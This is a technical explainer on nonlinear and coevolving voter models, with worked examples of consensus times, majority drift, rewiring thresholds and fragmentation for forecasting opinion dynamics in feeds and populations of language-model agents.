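# Forecasting opinion homogenisation and polarisation in AI-run feeds and language-model populations with nonlinear voter models

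## What the models describe and what a forecast must say

Voter models describe mathematically how opinions spread by copying. Each member of the population, or agent, can be a person, an account or a computer program. It holds one of two opinions and occasionally adopts the opinion of one of its contacts. Physicists and probability theorists have studied these models since the 1970s because simple rules produce patterns across a whole population, and these patterns can often be calculated exactly.

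A social media feed is software that selects which posts each user sees, and so determines who hears whom. Researchers also build populations of language-model agents, which read each other's messages and write replies. There, the designer's code or the agents' own choices determine who reads what. Anyone who runs or oversees such a system may want to know in advance whether its members will converge on one view, split into camps or stay mixed, and how soon. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) cover both feeds and language-model agents in *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the physics literature, and point out that data on real opinions remain sparse although models are abundant. A forecaster will therefore find it easier to choose a model than to get the numbers to put into it.

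### One update, worked by hand

The starting point is the linear voter model, which Redner (2018) describes in *Reality Inspired Voter Models* in three steps: pick an agent at random, let it adopt the opinion of one randomly chosen contact, and repeat until everyone agrees. Neither opinion is better than the other, news media have no influence, and each agent's contacts never change.

An account copies one of its contacts at random. If 3 of its 8 contacts disagree with it, its chance of switching is 3/8, or about 0.38. The model is called linear because this chance equals the share of contacts who disagree.

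A nonlinear voter model bends that relation. In the version used here, the chance of switching is the share of disagreeing contacts raised to a power q, the nonlinearity:

chance of switching = (disagreeing contacts / all contacts)^q

For the same account, the chance is 0.61 when q = 0.5 and 0.14 when q = 2. The next table gives the chance for other mixes of contacts.

| Contacts who disagree, out of 8 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
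|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

When q is a whole number, the formula describes an agent that consults q contacts and switches only if all of them disagree with it. This is a form of complex contagion, in which a behaviour spreads only with reinforcement from several contacts. A fractional q can't be interpreted this way and only describes the shape of a curve.

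Every figure in the q = 2 column is lower than the one beside it in the q = 1 column, so agents with q = 2 change their minds less often whatever their contacts think. Values of q above 1 still favour the majority, because more agents join it than leave it. Suppose 600 accounts hold opinion A, 400 hold B, and everyone can meet everyone. Over 1,000 updates at the starting odds, the linear model moves about 240 accounts from A to B and 240 from B to A, so the majority gains nothing on average. With q = 2, about 96 leave A and 144 join it. With q = 0.5, about 379 leave and 310 join, so the majority shrinks.

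People on a feed can also unfollow. A network whose links change in response to its agents' opinions is called an adaptive network, and the rule used here comes from Min and San Miguel (2017), *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*. A randomly chosen agent acts with the probability given by the formula above. If it acts, it picks one of its disagreeing contacts. With probability p, the rewiring probability, it drops that contact and links to a random agent who shares its opinion. Otherwise it adopts the contact's opinion. For the account with 3 disagreeing contacts, q = 2 and p = 0.2, the chance of switching opinion is 0.11, of replacing a contact 0.03, and of doing nothing 0.86. The same exponent sets how steeply both unfollowing and switching respond to disagreement. Real users may not respond equally steeply in both, so a forecaster with data on both should check.

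Two quantities describe the whole population. The opinion balance m, which physicists call magnetisation, is the share holding one opinion minus the share holding the other, and it runs from -1 to 1. An active link is a link between two agents who disagree. If our account switches opinion, its 3 active links become links of agreement and its 5 links of agreement become active, a net gain of 2, and m moves by 2 divided by the size of the population. If it rewires instead, the population loses one active link and m stays the same. Copying can raise or lower the number of active links, while rewiring always lowers it. Once no active links remain, no agent has a disagreeing neighbour to copy or drop, so opinions and links stop changing.

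The unit of time is a sweep, which has as many updates as there are agents, so each agent gets one turn on average. Because agents are picked at random, some get several turns in a sweep and roughly 37% get none.

### Where the models come from

Clifford and Sudbury published the voter model in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict. Holley and Liggett (1975) studied it as a problem in probability theory in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, whose title uses the name the model still has. For three decades, most work on the model assumed that each voter's contacts stayed fixed.

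In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (2006), Holme and Newman let opinions and links change together. They wanted to know whether communities of like-minded people form because friends come to agree or because people who agree become friends. Their agents could hold any of a large number of opinions, about one for every ten agents in the main simulations, and one parameter set how often an agent moved a link rather than copied a neighbour. As agents moved links less and copied more, the outcome changed at a definite value of the parameter from many small communities to one giant community. In *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics* (2007), Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel reduced the model to two opinions and let agents drop only contacts who disagreed with them, whereas Holme and Newman's agents could also drop contacts who agreed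 with them.

*The non-linear q-voter model* (Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras, 2009) introduced nonlinearity separately by having each agent consult q contacts instead of one. Min and San Miguel combined the two lines of work in 2017 in a model with both q and p. Their model reduces to the rule of Vazquez and colleagues at q = 1, and to a nonlinear voter model on a fixed network at p = 0.

The name "nonlinear voter model" does not identify a single rule. In its broad sense it covers any rule in which the chance of switching is a nonlinear function of the share who disagree, including rules with a sharp threshold. In the q-voter model of Castellano and colleagues, an agent whose q contacts do not all agree with one another still switches with some probability ε. This model matches the power rule only when ε = 0, as *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models*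 (2025) notes. For our account with q = 2, setting ε to one half raises the chance of switching from 0.14 to 0.38, the same as in the linear model. *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019), a review of q-voter models, records that some versions let an agent consult the same contact twice and others forbid it. Forbidding it lowers the 0.14 to 0.11, because after one disagreeing contact only 2 of the remaining 7 disagree. Starnini and colleagues advise readers to ignore the label and check the exact switching rule and whether agents ever change opinion spontaneously. If they do, the population can leave full agreement after reaching it.

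### Three claims a forecast can make

A forecast can predict the end state, the time to reach it, or the opinion that wins. Each prediction needs different evidence, and a model may be good at one and useless at another.

Min and San Miguel identified the end state with three measurements: the size of the largest connected group, the opinion balance, and the share of active links. The results below are for 1,000 agents who start evenly split.

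| End state | Largest connected group | Opinion balance m | Active links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: everyone holds the same opinion | about 1,000 | 1 or -1 | none |
| Coexistence: both opinions survive in one network and agents keep switching | about 1,000 | near 0 | a steady share |
| Fragmentation: the network breaks into separate groups, each agreed within itself | about 500 | near 0 | none |

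Polarisation here means that both opinions persist and most links join people who already agree. It is a matter of degree, and fragmentation is the extreme case. Political scientists also use the word for several other things, such as how far apart views are on a scale, but a model with only two opinions cannot represent those.

Real populations are less tidy than the table. Starnini and colleagues observe that a society can be in consensus without identical opinions, as long as they are similar enough by some chosen measure. The forecaster should fix the measure beforehand, for instance by counting 950 of 1,000 accounts on one side (m = 0.9) as consensus. The forecast also needs a date. The linear voter model always reaches consensus eventually in a finite population, so predicting consensus without a date is nearly useless. For q below 1, Min and San Miguel found that the lifetime of the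 mixed state grows exponentially with the number of agents, so coexistence is the right forecast for a large network over any period that matters to its owner.

Chance affects every run, so a forecast of the end state should give a probability for each possible outcome. If it gives consensus a probability of 70%, about 70 of 100 populations started in the same way should reach consensus by the stated date. An experimenter can run 100 populations of language-model agents to test this. A real feed has only one history, so the best substitute is to score the same forecasting method across many communities or topics.

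For the second claim, the models give a consensus time, the average number of sweeps until every agent holds the same opinion. The average alone is a poor forecast because single runs vary widely around it. Holme and Newman found that this variation, relative to the average, peaks close to the boundary between their two regimes, where a small change in users' habits matters most. A useful forecast of time therefore gives a range. It succeeds if, for example, its 80% ranges contain the observed time in about 80% of cases and are narrow enough to distinguish weeks from years. It should also beat a forecast that nothing will have changed by the deadline.

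The third claim, which opinion wins, is the one outsiders usually care about, and how well anyone can predict it depends on q. Redner shows that in the linear model, on a network where everyone has the same number of contacts, an opinion's chance of taking over the whole population equals its starting share. An opinion that starts with 600 of 1,000 accounts therefore wins 60% of the time, and a forecaster who always picks the larger side will be wrong 40% of the time, however good the data. With q above 1, drift favours the majority, and in a large population a modest lead becomes close to decisive. With q below 1, neither opinion may win for a very long time. From an exactly even start, with no bias towards either option, each opinion has a 50% chance for every q. Forecasts of the winner should be judged on calibration, meaning that opinions given a 60% chance should win about 60% of the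 time.

### The running example and its inputs

From here on, the numerical examples use a network of 1,000 accounts. Each account starts with 8 contacts chosen at random, and 500 accounts hold each opinion, so m = 0. One account switching opinion changes m by 0.002. There are 4,000 links, and about 2,000 of them are active at the start. Min and San Miguel simulated this same set-up 10,000 times for each setting they tried, so the hand calculations can be checked against their results.

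Turning the example into a forecast requires four inputs. The first is the response function, the measured chance that an agent adopts an opinion given what it sees of its contacts' opinions. The power rule is one guess at its shape, and q is the number to fit. Borrowing q from elsewhere is risky because majorities shrink when q is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, and published values fall on both sides. Min and San Miguel cite social impact theory, from psychology, for values below 1 and a fit to data on dying languages for a value of 1.3. An experimenter can measure a language model's response function by showing it many mixes of peer opinions and counting its answers.

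Next, the forecaster has to know the rewiring rule. Besides the probability p, this includes where replacement contacts come from and whether agents drop only contacts who disagree, as in the model of Vazquez and colleagues. On a feed, the replacement is often a recommendation, in which case the rule depends on both the software and the user.

A user's relevant contacts are the accounts whose posts appear in their feed, which can differ a good deal from the accounts they follow. The number of contacts matters, and so does how much it varies between users. In a star-shaped network, where one hub links to everyone and the others link only to the hub, Redner finds that a hub that disagrees with all the others still has a 50% chance of converting them, however many there are. The running example has no such hubs because every agent has 8 contacts. Where hubs exist, the dynamics also depend on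 whether the chosen agent copies a contact's opinion or passes its own to a contact.

The last input is the update rate, which converts sweeps into calendar time. If an account reconsiders the question once a day, 200 sweeps take a little under seven months; if it does so once a week, they take nearly four years. An error in the rate causes a proportional error in the forecast date. A forecast should also state the order of updates. The models update one agent at a time, whereas a simulation in which all agents answer in rounds changes many opinions at once, and Starnini and colleagues warn that the two procedures can lead to different outcomes.

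Redner describes extensions of the voter model without such measurements as "instructive theoretical games".

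## Calculating consensus time when contacts stay fixed

When the rewiring probability p is zero, the network's links never change. The simplest such network connects every agent to every other agent. Physicists call the calculation for this network mean-field theory, an approximation in which every agent responds to population averages instead of its own few contacts. The opinion balance m then changes through drift, which is an average push towards one side, and through random fluctuations, although the linear model has only the fluctuations.

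### Agreement by chance in the linear model

Let x be the share of agents who hold opinion A. An update adds an agent to A with probability x(1 − x), the chance of picking a holder of B who then copies a holder of A. It removes an agent from A with the same probability, so x has no drift.

When opinions are evenly split, half of all updates change an opinion. In a population of 1,000, that is about 500 switches per sweep, but they go in random directions, so the net change is typically about 22 accounts. Consensus requires a net change of 500 accounts. Because the distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time, this should take roughly (500/22)² sweeps, or a little over 500. The true average is longer because disagreeing pairs become scarce as the population nears consensus, which makes the net change per sweep smaller.

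Redner derives the exact figure. Let T(x) be the average number of sweeps still to go. One update takes 1/N of a sweep and leaves the population one step up, one step down or where it was:

T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x)·[T(x + 1/N) + T(x − 1/N)] + [1 − 2x(1 − x)]·T(x)

For large N this becomes x(1 − x)·T″(x) = −N, where T″ is the second derivative and T is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. (Redner's review prints this line with N on the other side, but the solution there is correct.) The solution is

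T(x) = −N·[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

At x = 0.5 this equals N ln 2, or 693 sweeps for 1,000 agents. Starting from a 60–40 split lowers the average only to 673 sweeps, and starting from 90–10 still takes 325.

Single runs vary around these averages, and the spread can be calculated. In *Ordering dynamics of nonlinear voter models*, Ramirez, Vazquez and colleagues (2023) show that in the linear model the share of active links, averaged over many runs, decays exponentially with a time constant of (N − 1)/2 sweeps. The chance that a run has not reached consensus decays at the same rate. From an even split, it is about 1.5·e^(−2t/N) after t sweeps, once t exceeds about N/3. For 1,000 agents, half the runs finish within about 550 sweeps, 38% are still going at the average of 693, and the middle 80% end between about 220 and 1,350. If accounts reconsider once a day, that range is seven months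 to nearly four years. Better data on the accounts would not narrow it, because it comes from chance.

Having only 8 contacts per account, as in the running example, slows consensus slightly. Agents copy their contacts, so they come to agree with them more often than with strangers, and fewer links are active, meaning that they join agents who disagree. Ramirez and colleagues use a pair approximation, which refines mean-field theory by also tracking how often linked agents disagree. For the linear model with k contacts each, it gives the share of active links as (k − 2)/(2(k − 1)) when opinions are split almost evenly. With 8 contacts that is 0.43, compared with 0.50 when everyone meets everyone. Opinions therefore change 6/7 as often, and consensus takes 7/6 as long, about 809 sweeps.

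### Drift when q differs from 1

Write a = (1 + m)/2 for the share holding A and b = (1 − m)/2 for the share holding B. In one sweep a fraction b of the updates falls on holders of B, and each of these agents switches with probability a^q. The share moving to A is therefore b·a^q, and the share moving the other way is a·b^q. Since each switch counts twice in m, this gives the drift equation of Min and San Miguel, with t in sweeps:

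dm/dt = 2[b·a^q − a·b^q]

At q = 1 the two terms cancel. For any other q the drift vanishes only at m = −1, 0 and 1, and the forecast depends on whether a small departure from m = 0 grows or shrinks. For small m, the product (1 − m)(1 + m)^q is close to 1 + (q − 1)m, and the equation reduces to

dm/dt ≈ (q − 1)·2^(1−q)·m

With q = 2 the rate is 0.5 per sweep, so a small lead doubles about every 1.4 sweeps. The first lead arises by chance and is typically a balance of about 1/√N, which for 1,000 accounts is 0.03, or a split of 516 to 484. Growing from there to a large majority takes about ln(√1,000)/0.5, or 7 sweeps. After that, almost every account still in the minority switches at its first update, so the minority shrinks by a factor of e each sweep. It falls to one account in about ln(1,000), or another 7 sweeps. The total is about 14 sweeps, or 2 ln N.

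Ramirez and colleagues checked this with 10,000 simulated runs for each population size. The time to consensus was about 2 ln N sweeps from an even split and grew as ln N from an uneven one. For the uneven case they estimate ln[(1 − m²)N/(4m²)] sweeps, which is 8.7 for a starting split of 600 to 400. The simulations took about half a sweep longer because the estimate covers only the time until one dissenter is left.

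Their calculation also shows that q = 3 has exactly the same drift as q = 2, because the agents' greater reluctance to switch cancels the majority's stronger pull. The rate of leaving an even split, (q − 1)·2^(1−q), peaks near q = 2.4 and then falls, reaching 0.16 at q = 6. Agents who need near-unanimity among their contacts therefore take longer to leave an even split than agents who need moderate support.

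Drift also makes the side that starts ahead more likely to win. Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* solves a model in which three randomly chosen agents all adopt the majority view among them. When everyone can meet everyone, the odds of A gaining an agent rather than losing one are the same as for q = 2, so the solution also applies here. A's chance of winning is the standard normal cumulative probability at m√N. With 1,000 agents, a side that starts with 510 wins 74% of the time, one with 520 wins 90%, and one with 550 wins 99.9%. In the linear model, those sides win 51%, 52% and 55% of the time.

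Having only 8 contacts slows consensus more for q = 2 than in the linear model, because it reduces contact between the two sides and the chance of switching depends on the square of local disagreement. The pair approximation puts the share of active links near the even split at 0.36. Compared with a fully connected population, the growth rate of a small lead falls from 0.5 to 0.23, and the rate at which the last minority disappears falls from 1 to 0.79. The running example therefore takes about 15 sweeps to leave the split and about 9 more to reach consensus, or roughly 24 in total, versus 14 when fully connected.

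### When the even split repairs itself

For q = 0.5 the rate is −0.71, so an imbalance halves in about one sweep. A population split 600 to 400 is near 550 to 450 a sweep later. Random changes keep moving the population away from an even split, but drift returns it towards one, so with 1,000 agents the count of A stays within about 22 of 500 most of the time.

Consensus remains possible because random fluctuations can always carry a finite population there. Ramirez and colleagues estimate the time to consensus by treating the balance of opinions as a particle that random kicks must push over a hill. The hill's height depends on q, and the time grows exponentially with the height times N. Multiplying the odds at each step of the climb gives a simpler formula with nearly the same result, in which the time grows roughly as 2^((1−q)N). For 1,000 agents and q = 0.5, that exceeds 10^140 sweeps.

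Population size therefore matters a great deal for experiments with a few dozen language-model agents. At q = 0.5, the average time to consensus from an even split is about 240 sweeps for 20 agents and roughly 130,000 for 40. In most runs with 20 agents, an experimenter who stopped after 50 sweeps would still see disagreement and would be wrong to call it permanent.

Consensus time is hardest to forecast when q is close to 1. Near q = 1 the drift rate is about q − 1 per sweep, while chance alone takes on the order of N sweeps to produce consensus, so drift dominates once |q − 1| exceeds about 1/N. For 1,000 agents, the linear formula therefore holds only if q is within about 0.001 of 1. For q slightly above 1, Ramirez and colleagues have a separate estimate, which gives about 280 sweeps for 1,000 agents at q = 1.01 from a 60–40 start, compared with 673 at q = 1. A measured q of 1.0 with an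 error of 0.1 is compatible both with consensus within weeks and with a split that outlasts the platform. The majority force β, which describes how steeply a language model responds to a majority among its peers, must be measured just as precisely.

The division into three regimes doesn't depend on the power rule. In *Majority versus minority dynamics*, Mobilia and Redner let groups of three adopt their majority's view with some probability and their minority's view otherwise. In a divided group, the majority rule converts one agent and the minority rule converts two, so the average change is zero when the majority rule applies two thirds of the time. The model then behaves like the linear voter model. When the majority rule applies more often than that, consensus time grows as ln N, and when it applies less often, consensus time grows exponentially in N. A forecaster who doubts that real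 users follow a power of q can still use the sign of the drift to identify the regime.

### Who links to whom

These times assume that contacts are spread across the whole population. If agents copy only their neighbours, the consensus time in the linear model grows as N² on a line, as N ln N on a flat grid, and as N in three or more dimensions. On a line, opinions form solid blocks, and only agents at the borders can switch. A border wanders at random, so crossing a distance L takes about L² sweeps. Moving some links in a ring of neighbours to random places removes most of this delay. Castellano, in *Effect of network topology on the ordering dynamics of voter models*, reports that the time on such a small-world network is again proportional to N.

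When q is above 1, local contacts cause larger departures from the logarithmic law. When Krapivsky and Redner ran their majority rule on a grid, one opinion usually took over quickly, but in the remaining runs the two opinions formed broad stripes with almost straight borders, and consensus took far longer. The most probable consensus time grew as about N^1.2 in two dimensions and N^0.7 in three. The figure of 14 or 24 sweeps would be badly wrong for language-model agents placed on a grid.

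The linear model reaches consensus faster when accounts have unequal numbers of contacts. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, find that the consensus time is multiplied by μ₁²/μ₂, where μ₁ is the average number of contacts and μ₂ is the average of the squared number of contacts. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accounts have 4 contacts each and 100 have 44. The average is still 8, but μ₂ is 208, so the factor is 0.31 and the fully connected estimate drops from 693 sweeps to about 213. Each opinion's chance of winning also changes, because accounts count in proportion to their number of contacts. If the 100 hubs all hold A and everyone else holds B, A starts with 10% of the accounts but 55% of the weight, and it wins 55% of the time.

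In many online networks, a few accounts have very many contacts, and the share of accounts with k contacts falls as k^(−ν). Sood and Redner find that consensus time still grows as N when ν is above 3. When ν is between 2 and 3, it grows as N^((2ν−4)/(ν−1)). For ν = 2.5 this is N^(2/3), and their simulations gave an exponent between 0.67 and 0.68.

These results assume that agents copy their contacts. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, compare copying with the reverse process, in which a chosen agent pushes its opinion onto a contact. If a slightly more persuasive opinion starts with one agent, its probability of taking over is proportional to that agent's number of contacts under copying and inversely proportional to it under pushing. Castellano finds that consensus time under pushing stays proportional to N for every ν above 2, so hubs no longer shorten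 it. Reading a feed resembles copying. However, follows often run one way, and *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) describes consensus times on uneven one-way networks as still poorly understood, so Sood and Redner's factor is a rough guide there.

In the linear voter model, clusters delay consensus surprisingly little unless links between them are rare. Masuda (2014), in *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, studied two fully connected groups with a limited number of links between them, each group starting evenly split between two opinions. The consensus time stayed near its value for a single population until the cross-links fell to about one per agent. Below that, it rose in inverse proportion to the number of cross-links, and with only a handful it grew as N². When cross-links are that rare, each group reaches its own consensus first. About half the time, both groups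 settle on the same opinion and consensus comes early. Otherwise it takes much longer, so the average consensus time is not typical of either case.

An agent in one of Masuda's groups with a single cross-link among about 500 contacts uses it once in 500 sweeps, so if every agent has one cross-link, each group copies across the divide about once per sweep. Accounts with 8 contacts use each link far more often. By the same arithmetic, two groups of 500 accounts in the running example would need only about 8 cross-links, out of 4,000 links in all, to behave almost as one population. Adding cross-links does not always speed up agreement, however. In *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes*, Gastner and Ishida (2019) started the two groups with opposite opinions and found that they agreed fastest at an intermediate number of cross-links, which grows as N^(3/2).

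Clusters are a much more serious obstacle to consensus with q = 2, because each group's majority keeps converting its own dissenters back. Suppose two groups start with opposite opinions and every agent has a share c of its contacts in the other group. Applying the drift equation to each group separately gives a stable split when c is below about 0.19, or about 0.16 if each agent has only 8 contacts. If 1 of those 8 contacts is in the other group, more than nine in ten members of each group would keep their side's opinion for a time that grows exponentially with group size. If 2 of the 8 are, the split collapses. These limits are approximate because the estimate ignores clumps of opinion inside each group. The linear model needs only a handful of cross-links to unite the groups, but the q = 2 model needs about a sixth of all contacts to be cross-links, so polarisation can persist even if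 nobody unfollows anyone.

### Thresholds and complex contagion

Sociologists reached the idea of reinforcement by a different route. In 1978 Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling modelled collective behaviour with thresholds, the number of others who must act before a person joins in. In Granovetter's best-known example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person riots unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the riot ends with one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. In 2002 Duncan Watts defined the threshold as a share of a person's contacts on a random network. With a threshold of 20%, someone with 4 contacts adopts once one of them has, and someone with 8 needs two. A single starter sets off a large cascade only if enough people who need just one adopter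 are connected to one another.

Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties between distant groups carry news furthest, and later work on small worlds found that a few such long ties suffice. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) examined what happens to this result when the adoption threshold is above one, meaning that a person needs more than one source before adopting. The result holds for simple contagion, in which one source is enough, as with a disease or a football score. Joining a strike or trying an unproven technology may require contact with several different people, rather than repeated contact with one, because early adopters bear more of the burden or because a claim becomes more credible when a second person confirms it.

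We can calculate by hand how long links affect each kind of contagion. In our example, 1,000 accounts form a ring, each account is linked to the four nearest on either side, and adoption proceeds in rounds.

| Contacts who must adopt first | Ring of neighbours | Random contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting with one adopter) | everyone adopts in 125 rounds | everyone adopts in about 5 rounds |
| 2 (starting with two linked adopters) | everyone adopts in about 167 rounds | adoption almost always stops at once |

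On the ring, neighbours share contacts, so an account just outside the group of adopters sees several of them. Random contacts have almost no contacts in common. The two starters reach 14 other accounts between them, and the chance that any account hears from both is about 5%. Centola and Macy conclude that complex contagion needs wide bridges, meaning several links between two neighbourhoods, while simple contagion needs only long ones. They found that as thresholds rise, it takes more random links to speed up spreading and fewer random links to prevent it.

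Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had 6 or 8 anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them registered for a health forum that only participants could join. Centola ran six trials, each with a matched pair of networks of 98 to 144 people. One network was clustered, like the ring, and the other had the same number of buddies per person, assigned at random. Over three weeks, registration reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email significantly raised the likelihood of joining, a third added less, and further emails had no detectable effect.

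Random assignment makes the comparison between networks convincing. But 38% of the members of the random networks joined, and almost none would have if joining strictly required two signals. Many people evidently needed only one signal, though reinforcement made them more likely to join.

Later models that take this into account have narrowed the original claim. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), even a little randomness in adoption makes long links speed up threshold contagion as well. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, give each exposure one probability of success until a person has met a set number of adopters, and a higher probability after that. They compare clustered and random networks across all combinations of the two probabilities. Random networks spread the behaviour at least as far in most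 cases. Clustered networks do better by a margin of 5% in at most 22% of the combinations, mainly where a single adopter almost never persuades and several almost always do. That set of combinations shrinks when people have more contacts or adopters stay influential for longer.

Centola's result falls within the region but is not typical. Before predicting whether clusters will help or hinder a behaviour, a forecaster should measure how often one contact is enough for someone to adopt it. That frequency may differ between signing up for a free forum and joining a protest.

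### Adoption that nobody reverses

The spread of adoption and a change of opinion can look alike on a chart, but they need different calculations. In Centola's experiment and in the model of Wan and colleagues, people who adopt never go back, and non-adopters don't influence others. The number of adopters can only rise until no one else is willing to adopt, so the useful forecasts are how many people will adopt and how quickly. Starnini and colleagues accordingly treat social contagion as a separate field from the opinion models they review.

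In a voter model, people can switch in either direction, and holders of B reinforce one another as effectively as holders of A. Clustering can therefore help a cascade but hinder consensus, because the shared contacts that spread a new behaviour around the ring also protect each block of opinion from the other. A curve of adoptions over time isn't enough to estimate q, because it doesn't show how readily people abandon what they adopted.

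On a feed, the distinction often depends on what the platform records. Shares and sign-ups accumulate because few users undo them, so a chart of them looks like a one-way cascade even while users' opinions move in both directions. The voter calculation needs repeated measurements of the same accounts' positions, including the switches back.

The next table shows how consensus time depends on q when opinions can change in both directions. It applies to a population that starts evenly split, with contacts chosen at random from the whole population.

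| q | Regime | How consensus time grows with N | 1,000 agents, all in contact | 1,000 agents, 8 contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (any q below 1) | Coexistence: drift restores the even split | Exponentially, about 2^((1−q)N) | More than 10^140 sweeps | Too long to matter |
| 1 | Chance alone: an opinion wins as often as its starting share | In proportion to N | 693 sweeps | About 809 sweeps |
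| 2 (any q clearly above 1) | Consensus: drift enlarges the first lead | As ln N | About 14 sweeps | Roughly 24 sweeps |

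## Adding rewiring to the calculation

When people can drop contacts who disagree with them, copying and rewiring both act on active links, which connect people who disagree. In Min and San Miguel's model, an agent acts with a probability equal to its share of disagreeing contacts, raised to the power q. It then either replaces one of those contacts, with probability p, or copies that contact's opinion. Each rewiring removes one active link, but the effect of copying depends on how many of the agent's contacts disagree with it. If an agent with one disagreeing contact out of 8 copies that contact, it then disagrees with the other 7, so the network gains 6 active links. If an agent with 7 disagreeing contacts out of 8 copies one of them, the network loses 6.

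### A formula for the active links

Min and San Miguel estimate the share of active links, ρ, with a pair approximation. At an even split, a random contact disagrees with probability ρ, so an agent acts with probability ρ^q. The approximation reads this as q consulted contacts all disagreeing, so it gives every acting agent q disagreeing contacts for certain, and each of its other k − q contacts disagrees with probability ρ. If the agent copies, the number of active links changes by

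k − 2q − 2(k − q)ρ

The share of active links holds steady when the average gain from copying equals the average loss from rewiring:

(1 − p)·[k − 2q − 2(k − q)ρ] = p

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = [(1 − p)(k − 2q) − p] / [2(1 − p)(k − q)]

With 8 contacts, q = 0.5 and p = 0.2, this is 0.45, so about 1,800 of the 4,000 links in the running example stay active. As p rises, the share falls, and it reaches zero at a critical value:

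p_c = (k − 2q) / (1 + k − 2q)

When active links are scarce, each copy adds about k − 2q of them and each rewiring removes one. In the linear model (q = 1) with 8 contacts (k = 8), six rewirings cancel one copy, so the critical rewiring probability p_c is 6/7. Above p_c, the active links run out and the network fragments. Below p_c, the drift described for fixed contacts determines the outcome, restoring an even split when q is below 1 and moving the population away from it when q is above 1.

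Min and San Miguel checked the formula on networks with 8 contacts per agent, averaging 100,000 runs for each of several population sizes.

| q | p_c from the formula | p_c in simulation | Outcome below p_c | Time to reach a final state below p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.83 | Coexistence | Exponential in N |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.68 | Consensus after a long mixed period | Proportional to N |
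| 2 | 0.80 | 0.47 | Consensus | Short |

The formula is 5% too high at q = 0.5, 26% too high at q = 1 and 70% too high at q = 2.

### What happens at each setting

The simulated thresholds give the following forecasts for the running example.

| p | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Coexistence | Slow consensus | Fast consensus |
| 0.6 | Coexistence | Slow consensus | Fragmentation |
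| 0.75 | Coexistence | Fragmentation | Fragmentation |
| 0.9 | Fragmentation | Fragmentation | Fragmentation |

When contacts were fixed and random, a strong pull towards the majority produced the quickest agreement. When accounts can change their contacts, it also makes the network split most easily. At p = 0.6, accounts that need little support to change their minds (q = 0.5) keep disagreeing within one network, while accounts that need a lot (q = 2) separate into two camps.

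The type of transition also depends on q. For q of 1 or less, the share of active links, which connect users who disagree, shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches the threshold, so this decline would be visible on a platform nearing fragmentation. For q = 2 the change is abrupt. The population usually ends in unanimity when p is just below 0.47, and in an even split between two separate groups when p is just above it. The jump becomes sharper as the population grows. Near this threshold, an error of 0.05 in p can therefore change the forecast from unanimity to an even split.

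In the linear model, rewiring slows consensus in two ways: it leaves fewer active links, and it replaces some of the actions that would have changed an opinion. By the formula, 1,000 accounts need on average 809 sweeps to reach consensus when contacts are fixed, about 1,050 at p = 0.2 and about 1,940 at p = 0.5. The figure for p = 0.5 is probably too low, because the formula overstates the share of active links as p nears the threshold. *Consensus time and conformity in the adaptive voter model* (2013) extends the linear model by letting agents use another opinion to help settle a disagreement. The linear model is the critical case in this wider family, and its consensus time grows in proportion to N.

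In Min and San Miguel's equations for q = 2, a small lead grows at the rate 2(1 − p)ρ². The running example then takes about 22 sweeps to leave the even split when p = 0.2 and about 37 when p = 0.4, compared with about 15 when contacts are fixed.

Fragmentation has its own timescale, which is longest for large q. In the extreme case p = 1, nobody changes opinion, and an active link between two accounts whose other contacts all agree with them lasts until one of them rewires it. Each account does so with probability (1/8)^q per turn, so the link lasts on average 1.4 sweeps at q = 0.5, 4 sweeps at q = 1 and 32 sweeps at q = 2. In the linear model (q = 1), all 2,000 active links would be gone after about 33 sweeps. With q = 2, a few remaining links would connect the camps for a couple of hundred sweeps, so a network can look connected long after its outcome is settled.

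### Why the formula fails where majorities pull hardest

The pair approximation assumes that active links are scattered evenly. Demirel, Vazquez and colleagues (2012), in *Moment-Closure Approximations for Discrete Adaptive Networks*, tested that assumption in the linear model by counting small patterns of agents in simulations with 100,000 agents and 4 contacts each. Near the threshold, the network has already split into two large camps with a few links between them. Occasionally an agent copies an opinion from the other camp and becomes a lone dissenter in its own. Most active links then belong to a few such dissenters.

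This matters more as q grows. In the running example, a new dissenter disagrees with 7 of its 8 contacts and acts with probability (7/8)^q on its turn. Each of those 7 neighbours disagrees only with the dissenter and acts with probability (1/8)^q.

| q | Dissenter acts | At least one neighbour acts (sum of the 7 chances) | Chance that a neighbour acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.47 | 73% |
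| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 13% |

(The middle column adds up the average number of neighbours who act in a sweep, so it can exceed 1.)

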